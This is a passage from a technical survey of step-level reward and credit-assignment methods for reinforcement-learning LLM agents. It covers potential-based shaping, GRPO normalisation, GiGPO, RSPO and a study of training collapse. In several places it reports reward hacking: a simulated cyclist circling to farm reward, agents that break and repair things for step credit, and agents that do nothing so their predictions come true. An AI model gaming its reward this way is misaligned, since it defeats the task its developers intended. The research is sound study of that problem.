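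Other tasks may give no sign of progress until the end. If a repair takes three edits and the tests fail until the third, a reward based on running the tests after each edit gives 0, 0 and 1. The agent learns no more from this than from the outcome reward. A designer can detect the problem in logs of earlier attempts, where almost all the step reward will fall on the last step. A worse sign is a total step reward that doesn't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones on the same task.

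The survey by Zhang (a different author from IGRPO's) calls this problem *weak local verifiability*. It is one of six problems that the survey looked for in 42 credit-assignment methods:

| Problem | Meaning | Methods that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak local verifiability | No program can tell whether an intermediate step is right | 32 |
| Transition non-closure | The same text can lead to different results, because hidden conditions differ | 24 |
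| Heterogeneous actions | Plans, tool calls and messages are too different to treat as equal units | 20 |
| Limited replay | Nobody can rerun a step under exactly the same conditions | 19 |
| Partial observability | The log leaves out something that affects the result | 10 |
| Agent coupling | One agent's action changes what another agent does | 7 |

Each number is a count of methods whose designs address a given problem. It doesn't measure how common the problem is in real tasks, and the 42 papers are not a random sample. Two researchers classified the papers independently and agreed on 223 of 252 judgements. After correcting for chance agreement, they agreed least on weak local verifiability, so the count of 32 for that problem is approximate.

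Zhang argues that process reward models from mathematics cannot be applied directly to agents. A reader can check a line of algebra as soon as it is written, but the quality of a search query depends on what it returns. This objection is weaker against IGPO and TRACE because both score a turn only after the search results arrive. However, both still assume that the results show whether the agent has made progress.

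### Steps have clear boundaries

A search agent's turns end where the software pauses for a search, so IGPO and TRACE have an obvious place to measure. A mathematical derivation without tools has no pauses, so the designer has to choose whether to measure after each token, line or longer passage. Coding agents have turns, but the turns can vary in size, since one command might list a directory and the next might rewrite ten files. For a robot, a step could be "open the fridge" or a motor signal that lasts a fraction of a second.

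Some rewards are more sensitive to this choice than others. TRACE's one-turn rewards add up to the same total however someone divides the attempt. IGPO's do not, because it rescales each gain before adding them up. It subtracts the average gain in the group and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that both are 0.5, measured in log-probability, which the conference version of IGPO uses. A search that gains 1.0 scores

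$$\frac{1.0 - 0.5}{0.5} = +1$$

If the agent makes the same progress in two searches that gain 0.5 each, and the average and standard deviation stay the same, both searches score 0. A turn that gains nothing scores −1. That penalty may be reasonable for a pointless search, but a coding agent has to run many commands that reveal nothing about the answer, such as installing a library.

A designer can test whether a reward depends on the arbitrary choice of how to divide attempts into steps by dividing the same attempts in two different ways and scoring them both times. If the ranking of the attempts changes, the reward depends on that choice. During training, this dependence would show up as turns that become longer or shorter without any improvement in the success rate.

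Steps can also differ in importance even when they are divided equally. Zhang contrasts a wrong choice of tool, which can ruin an attempt, with clumsy formatting, which usually does no harm. A step reward has to distinguish these errors by their effects, which is difficult without a way to try alternatives.

### The designer can restore a state and try something else

The most direct way to find out what a step contributed is to go back to the moment before it, do something else, and compare the results. Zhang defines the effect of a step as

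$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(\tau^{a}) - R(\tau^{a'}) \mid \text{same state before the step} \right]$$

where $a$ is the action that the agent took, $a'$ is an alternative, and $R(\tau^{a})$ and $R(\tau^{a'})$ are the final rewards of the attempts that continue from each. Zhang's first proposition gives conditions under which the average difference between such pairs of runs is an unbiased estimate of this effect. The designer has to restore the whole state, including the parts that the agent cannot see, and both actions have to be possible there. The two branches must then continue with the same policy, time limit, scoring rule and sources of randomness.

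For the Curious question, a designer could save the state just after the agent has learned the name Britney Spears, then start 20 runs that search for her birthplace and 20 that answer immediately. If 18 of the first group and 8 of the second succeed, the estimated effect of the search is 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5. This estimate depends on the alternative, and might be close to zero if the search were compared with a differently worded search for the same fact.

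IGPO and TRACE don't need restored states because they measure how predictable the gold answer has become, not the causal effect of a step. Zhang warns against treating information gain and causal contribution as the same thing. A designer who can restore states, even for a small sample of steps, can check whether the two agree.

A partial search over a fixed document collection is easy to restore, because the text so far contains nearly everything needed to continue it. IGRPO therefore starts several continuations from the same partial search, favouring partial searches in which the gold answer has become more probable. With a 3-billion-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues report an average exact-match score of 39.9%, compared with 35.5% when the same system chose partial searches at random. Training took 443 seconds per step, compared with 369 for IGPO.

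Returning to an earlier state takes longer in other environments. Zhang notes that restarting a software container or a browser session can take seconds to minutes, and a method that tries alternatives at every step has to do it many times. On a live website, the page may have changed in the meantime, or the site may refuse the second request because the agent has sent too many. Feeding the old text back to the model doesn't restore the environment. Zhang therefore recommends running the same action several times from what should be the same state. If the results vary a lot, small differences between the results of different actions aren't evidence that one action is better.

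GiGPO doesn't need to restore states because it compares attempts that happened to reach the same one. Whether this works seems to depend on the length of the task. When Zhang and colleagues allowed at most four turns, GiGPO averaged 37.0% with the smaller model, ahead of Search-R1's 32.5%. When Tao and colleagues allowed up to 60 turns, a version of GiGPO scored below plain GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus, by 2.3 points with the smaller model and 3.4 with the larger. A likely reason is that two long searches rarely pass through identical states, so the method has little to compare. This could be checked before training by counting how often states recur in existing logs.

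### Why a text log may not be enough

Zhang's second proposition is that estimating each step's effect from logs, without the restoring, can fail completely. In some cases, even unlimited logs are not enough to tell whether an action helps or hurts.

The proof is a small counterexample, which a web agent can illustrate. Suppose an agent has to pay for an order, and half the time a pop-up appears. The agent works from screenshots, but the log records only text, which is the same with or without the pop-up. The agent presses Escape before paying if it sees the pop-up and otherwise pays directly, and every attempt succeeds.

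In the log, half the attempts include Escape, half don't, and all of them have a reward of 1. At least two different websites could have produced it:

- On site A, the pop-up blocks the payment button, and pressing Escape without a pop-up does nothing.
- On site B, the pop-up blocks nothing, and pressing Escape without a pop-up cancels the order.

The next table shows the reward for each action on each site. The entries in bold are the ones that the agent's behaviour produces.

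| Situation | Site A, Escape | Site A, no Escape | Site B, Escape | Site B, no Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | **1** | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| No pop-up | 1 | **1** | 0 | **1** |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Pressing Escape raises the average reward by 0.5 on site A and lowers it by 0.5 on site B. But the logs are identical, because the bold entries are the same for both sites. A method that learns only from the logged text, actions and rewards must give Escape the same credit on both sites, which will be wrong on at least one of them.

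Saving the screenshots would show when the pop-up appeared, but the log would still not show what happens when the agent acts differently, because it always did the same thing in each situation. Zhang's conditions for learning from logs require that both actions occur in comparable situations and that nothing else that affects the result influenced the choice between them. The designer can test the alternatives directly by restoring the state. On a screen with the pop-up, the designer tries paying without pressing Escape and sees whether the payment goes through. On a screen without the pop-up, the designer presses Escape before trying to pay.

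The example is extreme, since the agent never varies its behaviour and never fails. Real logs usually contain some variation. But files the agent hasn't opened, data on a remote server and the grip of a robot's hand can all cause the same problem as the pop-up, and more logs of the same kind won't fix it.

### Actions add information and seldom break anything

A search does not change the document collection. A poor query uses one of the agent's turns and some of its context window, and it may return a misleading passage, but it does not erase earlier findings. A reward can therefore credit a discovery once without revisiting it, as S3-R1 does with supporting documents.

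A reward that counts achievements, as S3-R1 counts documents, lets an agent keep credit for progress it later undoes. For example, a coding agent can repair a function at turn 10 and overwrite the repair at turn 30, or a household robot can heat a potato and then drop it. Rewards based on changes, like those of IGPO and TRACE, can in principle become negative when the agent makes things worse, but only if the damage shows in the text. If an agent deletes a file and the command prints nothing, for example, the probability of the reference answer will hardly change.

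One sign of this problem is that failed attempts receive high step rewards. Another is that the agent repeatedly breaks and repairs the same thing, if each repair earns a reward. A designer can test for the problem by adding a destructive action to the end of a successful attempt and checking whether the total step reward falls.

An agent's actions can also do damage outside the training run. Zhang mentions agents that send real requests to other services, modify files or post to the web. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and most early ones are clumsy, so these tasks require an isolated copy of the environment whatever reward is used.

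### Comparing five kinds of task

Mathematics problems with a numerical answer have most of the six properties, and the main one they lack is clear boundaries between steps. Zhang adds that a task doesn't have these properties just because it consists of text. Coding tasks have no short reference answer and their actions can do harm, so a designer can't use IGPO or TRACE unchanged. But the designer can still reward test results, or save the files and compare alternatives from that saved state. For most of the properties, whether web and robot tasks have them depends on whether the agent works in a simulation.

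| Check | Question answering with search | Mathematics | Coding | Web | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check the result | Yes | Yes for final answers; proofs need a proof checker | Yes, as far as the tests are good | Often in simulated sites, seldom on live ones | Yes in simulation; otherwise needs sensors or people |
| The reference is short and nearly unique | Yes | Yes for final answers, no for proofs | No | Only when the task is to look up a fact | No |
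| Progress shows partway | Mostly | Partly | Partly, if tests cover parts of the task | Partly, since servers hide some of the state | Yes in simulation, partly elsewhere |
| Steps have clear boundaries | Yes | No, unless the model uses tools | Yes, but steps differ greatly in size | Yes, but steps differ in importance | Only with high-level commands |
| The designer can restore a state | Nearly, with a fixed collection | Nearly, by reusing the text | Yes with saved containers, at a cost | Only in simulated sites | Only in simulation |
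| Actions seldom break anything | Yes | Mostly, though an early error can mislead later steps | No | No | No |

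## Adding step rewards without changing the goal

Rewarding a usable sign of progress as well as the outcome may favour different behaviour from rewarding the outcome alone. In the standard example, from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that one way of adding rewards cannot make such circles worthwhile.

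### The shaping theorem

Ng and colleagues assign every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which measures how far the task has progressed. An agent that moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ receives, on top of the task's own reward,

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$. When $\gamma = 1$, the extra reward is the change in potential. According to the theorem, the same policies are best with or without the extra reward, whatever potentials the designer picks.

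Adding up the extra rewards over an attempt of $T$ steps shows why:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[ \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in the middle appears twice with opposite signs, so the two terms cancel. For example, $\Phi(s_1)$ enters as $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first step and as $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the second. If the attempt ends at a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. All attempts at a task start in the same state, so the extra rewards shift every total by the same amount and leave the ranking of all policies unchanged.

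Take the chore of putting a hot potato on the countertop. Let the potential be 0 at the start, 0.3 while the agent holds a cold potato, 0.6 while it holds a hot one, and 0 when the attempt ends. With $\gamma = 1$, a successful attempt might go like this:

| Action | Shaping reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the potato | +0.3 | 0 |
| Put it back | −0.3 | 0 |
| Pick it up again | +0.3 | 0 |
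| Heat it | +0.3 | 0 |
| Put it on the countertop | −0.6 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 1 |

Picking the potato up and putting it back earns no net reward, however often the agent does it. With a flat bonus of 0.3 for every pick-up, ten rounds would earn 3 points, three times as much as finishing the chore. A single step in the loop can still earn a reward, as the first pick-up does here, so the guarantee only helps an algorithm that takes later rewards into account.

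The factor $\gamma$ matters whenever training discounts rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the plain change in potential, picking up the potato would add 0.3, and putting it back one step later would subtract only 0.27 after discounting. Each loop would therefore add 0.03. With the factor, picking it up adds 0.27 and the loop totals zero. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions that language models generate, notes that its rewards do not enforce this correction and therefore carry no guarantee of leaving the goal unchanged.

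Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, their form is the only one guaranteed to preserve the goal when the designer knows nothing more about the task. But the theorem does not guarantee faster learning, since random potentials satisfy it just as well as informed ones. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates whether shaping preserves the goal from whether it makes the task easier, and finds much less theory on the second question.

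### What the potential may depend on

In the original theorem, the potential depends only on the state. Later work relaxed this in ways that suit language-model agents, which see the state mostly through a transcript. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the guarantee still holds when the potential depends on the history of states. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Eck and colleagues had already extended the guarantee to agents that see only part of the state, using potentials that depend on the agent's beliefs.

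Devlin and Kudenko extended potential-based shaping in 2012 to potentials that change over time. A designer who re-estimates the potential during training can use their result by recording each state's potential when the agent reaches it and using that same value in both differences that include it, so that the two terms cancel.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that if a potential depends on the agent's next action, the agent has to add the potential back to its value estimates when it chooses an action, or the guarantee fails. A language model samples its next action directly from its own probabilities, so it has no such step. It is safer to score the state that an action leads to than the action itself.

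According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues found that a method specialists had developed for converting rewards into potentials without changing the best policy could still change it. Their replacement reduces the shaping reward to zero by the end of training.

### Where the potential has to end

The sum also contains the final potential, which depends on what the agent did. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) writes the shaped score of an attempt that stops after $H$ steps as

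$$R'(\tau) = R(\tau) + \gamma^H \Phi(s_H) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If $\Phi(s_H)$ differs between attempts, the agent is no longer maximising the original reward. Suppose the potato agent keeps the potential it has reached when an attempt stops, and a finished chore has a potential of 0.9. One policy finishes the chore in half of its attempts and ends the rest with nothing. A more cautious policy finishes in 40% of its attempts and runs out of time in the rest while holding a hot potato.

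| Policy | Average outcome | Average score with final potential kept |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes 50%, otherwise ends with nothing | 0.50 | 0.5 × 1.9 = 0.95 |
| Finishes 40%, otherwise holds a hot potato | 0.40 | 0.4 × 1.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.12 |

Keeping the final potential pays for partial completion, and here it reverses the order of the two policies.

The usual correction, which Grześ proposed in 2017, is to set the potential to zero in every state where an attempt ends. This must include attempts that the time limit cuts off. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition normally subtracts the potential that the previous one added, but no transition follows the last state to subtract its potential. With this correction, an agent that runs out of time while holding the hot potato gets −0.6 on its last step. Any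 final potential shared by all attempts would work without discounting, but with discounting it must be zero because $\gamma^H$ depends on the length of the attempt.

Some researchers give up the guarantee on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that a final potential of zero gives every failed attempt the same total, and keeps non-zero final potentials to speed up learning. Several rewards for search agents also give up the guarantee, without presenting this as a trade-off. For example, S3-R1's credit for supporting documents works like a potential that counts the documents found so far and never returns to zero, and TRACE also lets a failed attempt keep the reward it earned. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* similarly notes that one-time milestone bonuses can change which attempts score best, even though an agent can't collect them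 repeatedly. It considers bonuses at every step worse, because they can favour long attempts or delay the ending.

This trade-off is unavoidable when GRPO gives each attempt a single score. If the final potential is zero, shaping shifts every score in a group by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average removes the shift. Shaping does have an effect if the final potential varies between attempts, but the theorem no longer applies. The designer therefore has to credit steps individually to benefit from shaping within the conditions of the theorem.

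### When a change in potential can serve as an advantage

An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so an update can weight each action by the rewards from that step onward. With a final potential of zero and no discounting, the shaping rewards from step $t$ onward add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$. Shaping therefore has the same effect as subtracting a baseline of $\Phi(s_t)$ from the later outcome. This reduces noise if the potential is a good estimate of that outcome.

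The natural choice of potential is the value function $V(s)$, the average reward the policy collects from state $s$ onward. With an outcome reward of 0 or 1 and no discounting, this is the policy's chance of success from that state. In slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) notes that a potential equal to the best achievable value would make learning easy, because the shaped value would be zero everywhere.

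If the value function is exact, the update doesn't even need the later rewards. Shen and colleagues derive that the quantity

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

averages to the advantage of the action at step $t$. PPO does this in its simplest form, with the critic's estimates as $V$, and a designer can do the same with any good estimate of the chance of success. When $V$ is only approximate, the estimate may be biased.

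Suppose the agent in the potato example has to put the potato down to free a hand for the microwave door, and that doing so raises its chance of success from 0.4 to 0.5. The true advantage is +0.1, but the potentials above give −0.3. Because of this bias, an update that uses only the change in potential will discourage a useful action. Counting later rewards as well avoids the problem, because the agent gets the 0.3 back when it picks the potato up again. So a rough measure of progress is safe as a shaping reward but may not be safe as an advantage.

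The potentials in the original experiments were fairly rough. In one grid world, each step cost 1 and the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, which makes five subgoals. Klassen gives the potential as

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\, t$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals completed and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. If $t$ is 50 and the agent has two flags, the potential is −25. A designer could build similar potentials for any task with countable subgoals.

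Algorithms differ in how much they gain from such estimates. Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several algorithms that learn action values, adding a potential has the same effect on the updates as changing the initial value estimates. GRPO keeps no value estimates, so it cannot benefit in this way.

### How GRPO cancels the weight on a step reward

Designers usually multiply a shaping reward by a small weight, on the assumption that a small reward can do only small harm. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make that assumption false. Take four attempts that all fail, so that their outcome rewards are all 0, and let their shaping rewards add up to 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06. The mean is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.0141, so the advantages are

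$$\frac{-0.02}{0.0141} = -1.41, \quad 0, \quad 0, \quad \frac{+0.02}{0.0141} = +1.41$$

Making the weight ten times smaller changes the totals to 0.002, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.006. The differences and the standard deviation also shrink tenfold, so the advantages are still −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. In a group with two successes and two failures and no shaping, a success gets an advantage of +1. The update therefore gives more weight to a difference of 0.02 between failures than to a success.

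One success in the group is enough to prevent this. If the last attempt had succeeded and scored 1.06, the standard deviation would be about 0.44 and the advantages −0.61, −0.56, −0.56 and +1.73, so the shaping rewards would hardly matter. The danger is therefore greatest early in training and on hard tasks, where whole groups fail.

### The "Dark Room" experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested how much damage this amplification does. The title refers to the puzzle of why living things don't retreat to a dark room, where nothing surprising happens, if they minimise surprise as some theories claim. The study covers 74 preregistered training runs, a few of which were unfinished when it appeared in July 2026. The runs trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and a synthetic world of rooms and devices with hidden rules.

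The step reward in these runs was based on how well the agent predicted its next observation. At each step the agent predicted a few features, such as its location and whether it would see any objects, and a program scored the prediction from 0 to 1 against what happened. The reward was 0.1 times the change in that score since the previous step. These rewards add up to at most 0.1 over a whole attempt, while the reward for success in ALFWorld was 10.

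All eleven runs collapsed when this reward had a fixed weight and GRPO's usual division was kept, nine on ALFWorld and two on WebShop. With the 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the success rate rose to 34% by training step 25, started to fall at about step 45 and reached zero at step 85. It reached zero at step 30 with the smallest model and at step 65 with the largest. By the time the success rate reached zero, the agents' predictions were always right and every attempt ran to the 50-step limit.

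Wang replayed attempts by a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent. It visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy agent of the same size, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. Only 0.5% of its commands were invalid, compared with 17.3% for the healthy agent. A developer who monitored only prediction accuracy and valid commands would have seen an improvement.

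Reducing the weight did not help, as the algebra predicts. Runs with weights of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 all collapsed, and in each run the advantages reached between 7 and 9 in groups where every attempt failed. These are larger than the 1.41 in the example because the software treated each step as a separate sample and normalised up to 200 steps together. One outlier among 200 values can have an advantage of about 14. Normalising by step also means that a final potential of zero does not prevent large advantages in these groups, since step rewards vary even when their totals are equal.

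Wang then changed one part of the method at a time. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld for the 4-billion-parameter model with one random seed. The middle column averages the last six checks during training, and the last column gives the finished model's success rate on 140 test tasks.

| Version | End of training (%) | Final test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5 | 42.9 |
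| GRPO with prediction reward | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| No prediction reward and no division | 52.6 | 57.9 |
| Prediction reward, but dropping groups where every attempt fails | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| Prediction reward normalised separately, then capped | 31.2 | 27.9 |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the model still did at least as well without the prediction reward. Results with other algorithms also suggest that dividing within groups caused the collapse. GiGPO, which divides within groups, collapsed with the same reward. PPO, which has no groups, did not collapse, and neither did RLOO, which subtracts a group average without dividing, or REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

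This problem can also occur when a group doesn't fail completely, as in WebShop. WebShop's reward is a score between 0 and 1, so attempts seldom tie exactly, but the scores can still vary too little to outweigh the prediction rewards. In a 1,000-product version, the success rate with prediction rewards never exceeded 9.4% and averaged 1.0% at the end of training, compared with 60.4% without them. Removing the division brought the rate back to 59.4%.

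Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random numbers that varied by the same amount. That run ended at 23.4%, well below the baseline, but did not get stuck at zero. Amplified noise slows learning, but total collapse seems to require a reward that the agent can control. When Wang resumed one collapsed run from a late checkpoint without the division, it stayed at 0% for another 50 steps. Fading the reward out worked only when the fade ended early in training, before the decline began.

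### The placebo result and the study's limits

Wang also trained the model to imitate the correct description of the next observation, using an extra loss alongside GRPO instead of a reward. On the 140-task test, the 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 59.5% over three seeds, compared with 44.1% for the baseline.

The gain does not seem to come from learning to predict, since nonsense text worked about as well as correct descriptions or better. On the first seed, correct descriptions gave 68.6%, descriptions shuffled between steps 81.4%, text from an unrelated vocabulary 87.1%, and bare random words 67.9%. On the second seed, shuffled descriptions beat correct ones by 67.9% to 57.9%. Doubling the number of updates without any extra text gave 48.6%, close to the baseline, so additional computation does not explain the gain. Wang concludes that the extra update acts as a regulariser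 and that the content of the predictions has no measurable effect. These placebos test the extra loss, not the reward. The extra loss can also make training fail, as two of three runs with the 8-billion-parameter model and correct descriptions collapsed.

The algebra holds for any step reward that goes through the same division, but the collapses are evidence about a narrower case. Wang's potential scores the agent's own predictions, so it depends on the policy and the shaping theorem does not cover it. The agent can also easily make its predictions come true by doing nothing. Many other step rewards don't have this shortcut. For example, IGPO improved search agents even though it also divides its turn rewards by a standard deviation within the group. Its reward rises only when the gold answer becomes more probable, and repeating an action is unlikely to make it so. In Dou's experiments with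 CIGPO, differences in turn reward between tied attempts may even have kept training from collapsing.

Wang's runs were also small, using a quarter of the usual training budget for ALFWorld. Published GRPO agents trained with full budgets succeed on about 73 to 83% of tasks. Weaker agents produce more groups in which every attempt fails, so the setup probably exaggerates how often the problem arises. Most runs used groups of 4, although the reward also caused collapse in groups of 8 and 16. All the comparisons used one family of models and one kind of prediction, and most variants had a single seed.

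### Keeping step rewards at their intended size

The simplest remedy is mean-only normalisation, which subtracts the group's average and skips the division. The four failed attempts then get advantages of −0.02, 0, 0 and +0.02, which shrink in proportion to the weight. Wang recommends this to anyone who has to add a step reward to GRPO. The evidence so far shows that it prevents harm, but not that it makes the step reward useful. In the synthetic world, one version of the prediction reward with mean-only normalisation reached 34.3%, compared with 10.7% for ordinary GRPO. But that comparison changed both the normalisation and the reward, and on ALFWorld changing the normalisation alone raised the final test score by 15 points.

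Another remedy is to normalise only the outcome reward and add the step credit afterwards. TRACE does this, so halving the weight on its turn credits halves their effect. It scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on long searches, which is the clearest positive result for this arrangement. The step credit has to keep its original scale. In the last row of Wang's table, the prediction reward was normalised separately, which stretched even tiny differences up to the cap, and the agent did worse than with no step reward.

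A more elaborate approach uses step rewards to find good attempts but never to score them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, alternate between two kinds of reward in a repeating cycle:

1. They copy the current policy and train the copy on step rewards for three updates.
2. The copy attempts a batch of tasks. Liu and colleagues discard the step rewards of these attempts and label each one with its outcome reward.
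3. They train the original policy for three updates on outcome rewards only. One-eighth of the data in each update comes from the copy's attempts, with preference for the most successful, and the rest from the policy's own.
4. They throw the copy and its attempts away and start again from the updated policy.

The step rewards in these experiments came from a 3-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues trained it to score each step so that the scores for an attempt add up to its final reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter agent, the success rates were:

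| Algorithm | ALFWorld (%) | ALFWorld with RSPO (%) | WebShop (%) | WebShop with RSPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.0 | 74.7 | 65.1 | 70.6 |
| GiGPO | 88.8 | 90.4 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| PPO | 68.0 | 76.6 | 57.3 | 69.3 |

Each figure is an average over three seeds, and some of the gains are no larger than the variation between seeds. However, RSPO did better in all six of these comparisons, and in all six with a 7-billion-parameter agent. The larger agent's average gains were 2.4 points on ALFWorld and 4.0 on WebShop. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger model tries a wide enough range of approaches without help.

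The alternation matters because training on the step rewards alone can lead to reward hacking. On WebShop, the agent's average step reward rose throughout such training, while its success rate rose at first and then fell. Longer phases of step-reward training also removed RSPO's advantage over GRPO. In a separate set of WebShop runs, GRPO reached 61.7%, while RSPO reached 66.4% with three updates per phase but only 61.7% with five or ten.

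With the settings in the paper, RSPO generates 896 attempts for every three updates of the final policy, while GRPO would generate 384. The extra attempts alone don't explain RSPO's gain. When Liu and colleagues trained the copy on outcome rewards and left the rest of the procedure unchanged, the WebShop success rate was 64.1%, slightly below ordinary GRPO and 6.5 points below RSPO.

The step rewards also have to be reasonably accurate. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the step scores, which range from −1 to 1. At a noise level of 0.1, the success rate fell from 66.4% to 64.1%. At 0.3 it was 60.9%, slightly worse than GRPO without step rewards. Liu and colleagues still describe the method as robust because the agent did not collapse.

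## Rewarding steps that no program can check

For many intermediate steps, a designer has no test to run. When an agent researching a market report reads one source and skips another, nothing in its environment marks the choice as right or wrong. The designer can assign credit by comparing the final results that followed different actions, or use another model to score the step. Comparing results requires a trustworthy outcome reward and enough comparable attempts. Using a model's score requires neither, but the policy can learn to raise that score without doing better work.

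### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, especially early in training, when agents wander back to pages or rooms they have already visited. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeats as ready-made comparisons. Their method, GiGPO, samples a group of attempts as GRPO does. A program then looks for states that occur more than once, whether in different attempts or within one, and collects the actions that the agent took from each. Every action gets a discounted return, which is the sum of all later rewards, discounted by $\gamma$ per step. The final advantage is

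$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

where $A^E$ compares the whole attempt with the others in its group, and $A^S$ compares the action's discounted return with those of other actions from the same state. Feng and colleagues set $\omega$ to 1 and $\gamma$ to 0.95.

Take two attempts at a WebShop purchase, based on an example in the paper. In one, the agent clicks the second item on the results page, sees that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In the other, the agent clicks through to the next page of results and never finds the product. With a reward of 1 for success and mean-only normalisation, the three actions on the results page get these values:

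| Action | Discounted return | $A^S$ | GiGPO advantage | Advantage without $A^S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.85 | +0.50 |
| Second item | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 | −1.10 | −0.50 |

The wrong click still earns +0.75 because the agent recovered from it. It earns less than the right click only because of the discount, and with $\gamma = 1$ the two would get equal credit. GiGPO therefore works well for distinguishing actions that lead to different results, but less well for identifying mistakes that the agent later repairs.

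Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate that weak distinction. Suppose two attempts leave the same state by different routes and both succeed, with returns of 0.95 and 0.90. The division turns their step advantages from ±0.025 into ±1. Feng and colleagues tested the method with and without this division, using groups of eight attempts and three random seeds.

| Model size and task | GRPO (%) | GiGPO with division (%) | GiGPO without division (%) |
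|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, ALFWorld | 72.8 | 86.7 | 86.1 |
| 1.5 billion, WebShop | 56.8 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| 7 billion, ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.8 | 90.2 |
| 7 billion, WebShop | 66.1 | 72.8 | 75.2 |

Both versions beat GRPO by 7 to 14 points, and the choice of normalisation matters much less. The gains also appear with image input. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, a 3-billion-parameter model given the board as an image reached 81.0%, compared with 67.1% for GRPO.

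GiGPO requires no extra attempts and no second model. Finding the repeated states and calculating the step advantages took 0.54 seconds in a training iteration of about 363 seconds. The paper reports an overhead of less than 0.002%, but 0.54 out of 363 seconds is about 0.15%, which is still negligible.

### When states do not recur

On ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the distinct states in a group came up only once. Early in training, agents visited more than a fifth of the states at least ten times, because they looped or issued commands that did nothing. Later, they visited most states six to eight times, which suggests that all eight attempts were taking much the same route.

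States repeat less often in other tasks. For a coding agent, the state includes the contents of every file, so two attempts share a state after an edit only if they made the same edit. They will often share the first few steps, such as listing the directory, and then never reach the same state again. Feng and colleagues point out that when no state repeats, $A^S$ is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO, so in theory the designer loses nothing by trying it.

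TRACE's long searches are harder to reconcile with that argument, because a lack of repeated states should make GiGPO score about the same as GRPO, and it scored lower. In the controlled comparison by Tao and colleagues, GiGPO scored 27.7 on BrowseComp-Plus against GRPO's 30.0 with the 4-billion-parameter model, and 33.0 against 36.4 with the larger one. It also scored lower on all three live-web benchmarks at both sizes. Chance could account for some of the gap, since these results come from only two pairs of trained models and Tao and colleagues report no variation between runs.

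False matches are one possible cause. GiGPO needs a rule for deciding when two states are the same, which *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) formalises as a *state identifier*, a function that returns 1 for equivalent states and 0 otherwise. *TREEHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) reports that in question answering, GiGPO matches search histories by text similarity. Two long histories can look alike although only one contains the decisive passage, and GiGPO then credits or blames the next action for a difference that existed before it. The discount could also do harm, because at 0.95 per turn, a success 60 turns away is worth only 0.046. If the baseline kept that setting, it would have favoured short searches on a benchmark that rewards long ones.

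A looser rule for matching states produces more comparisons, including more false ones. Even requiring an exact match on the latest observation can be too loose, because an agent at the countertop holding a hot potato may see the same text as one that arrived empty-handed. Feng and colleagues suggest matching states approximately, by comparing numerical representations of their text, but they did not test this. A designer can count how often states recur in existing logs and read some of the matched pairs to see whether the same next action would make sense in both states.

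### Creating comparisons by branching

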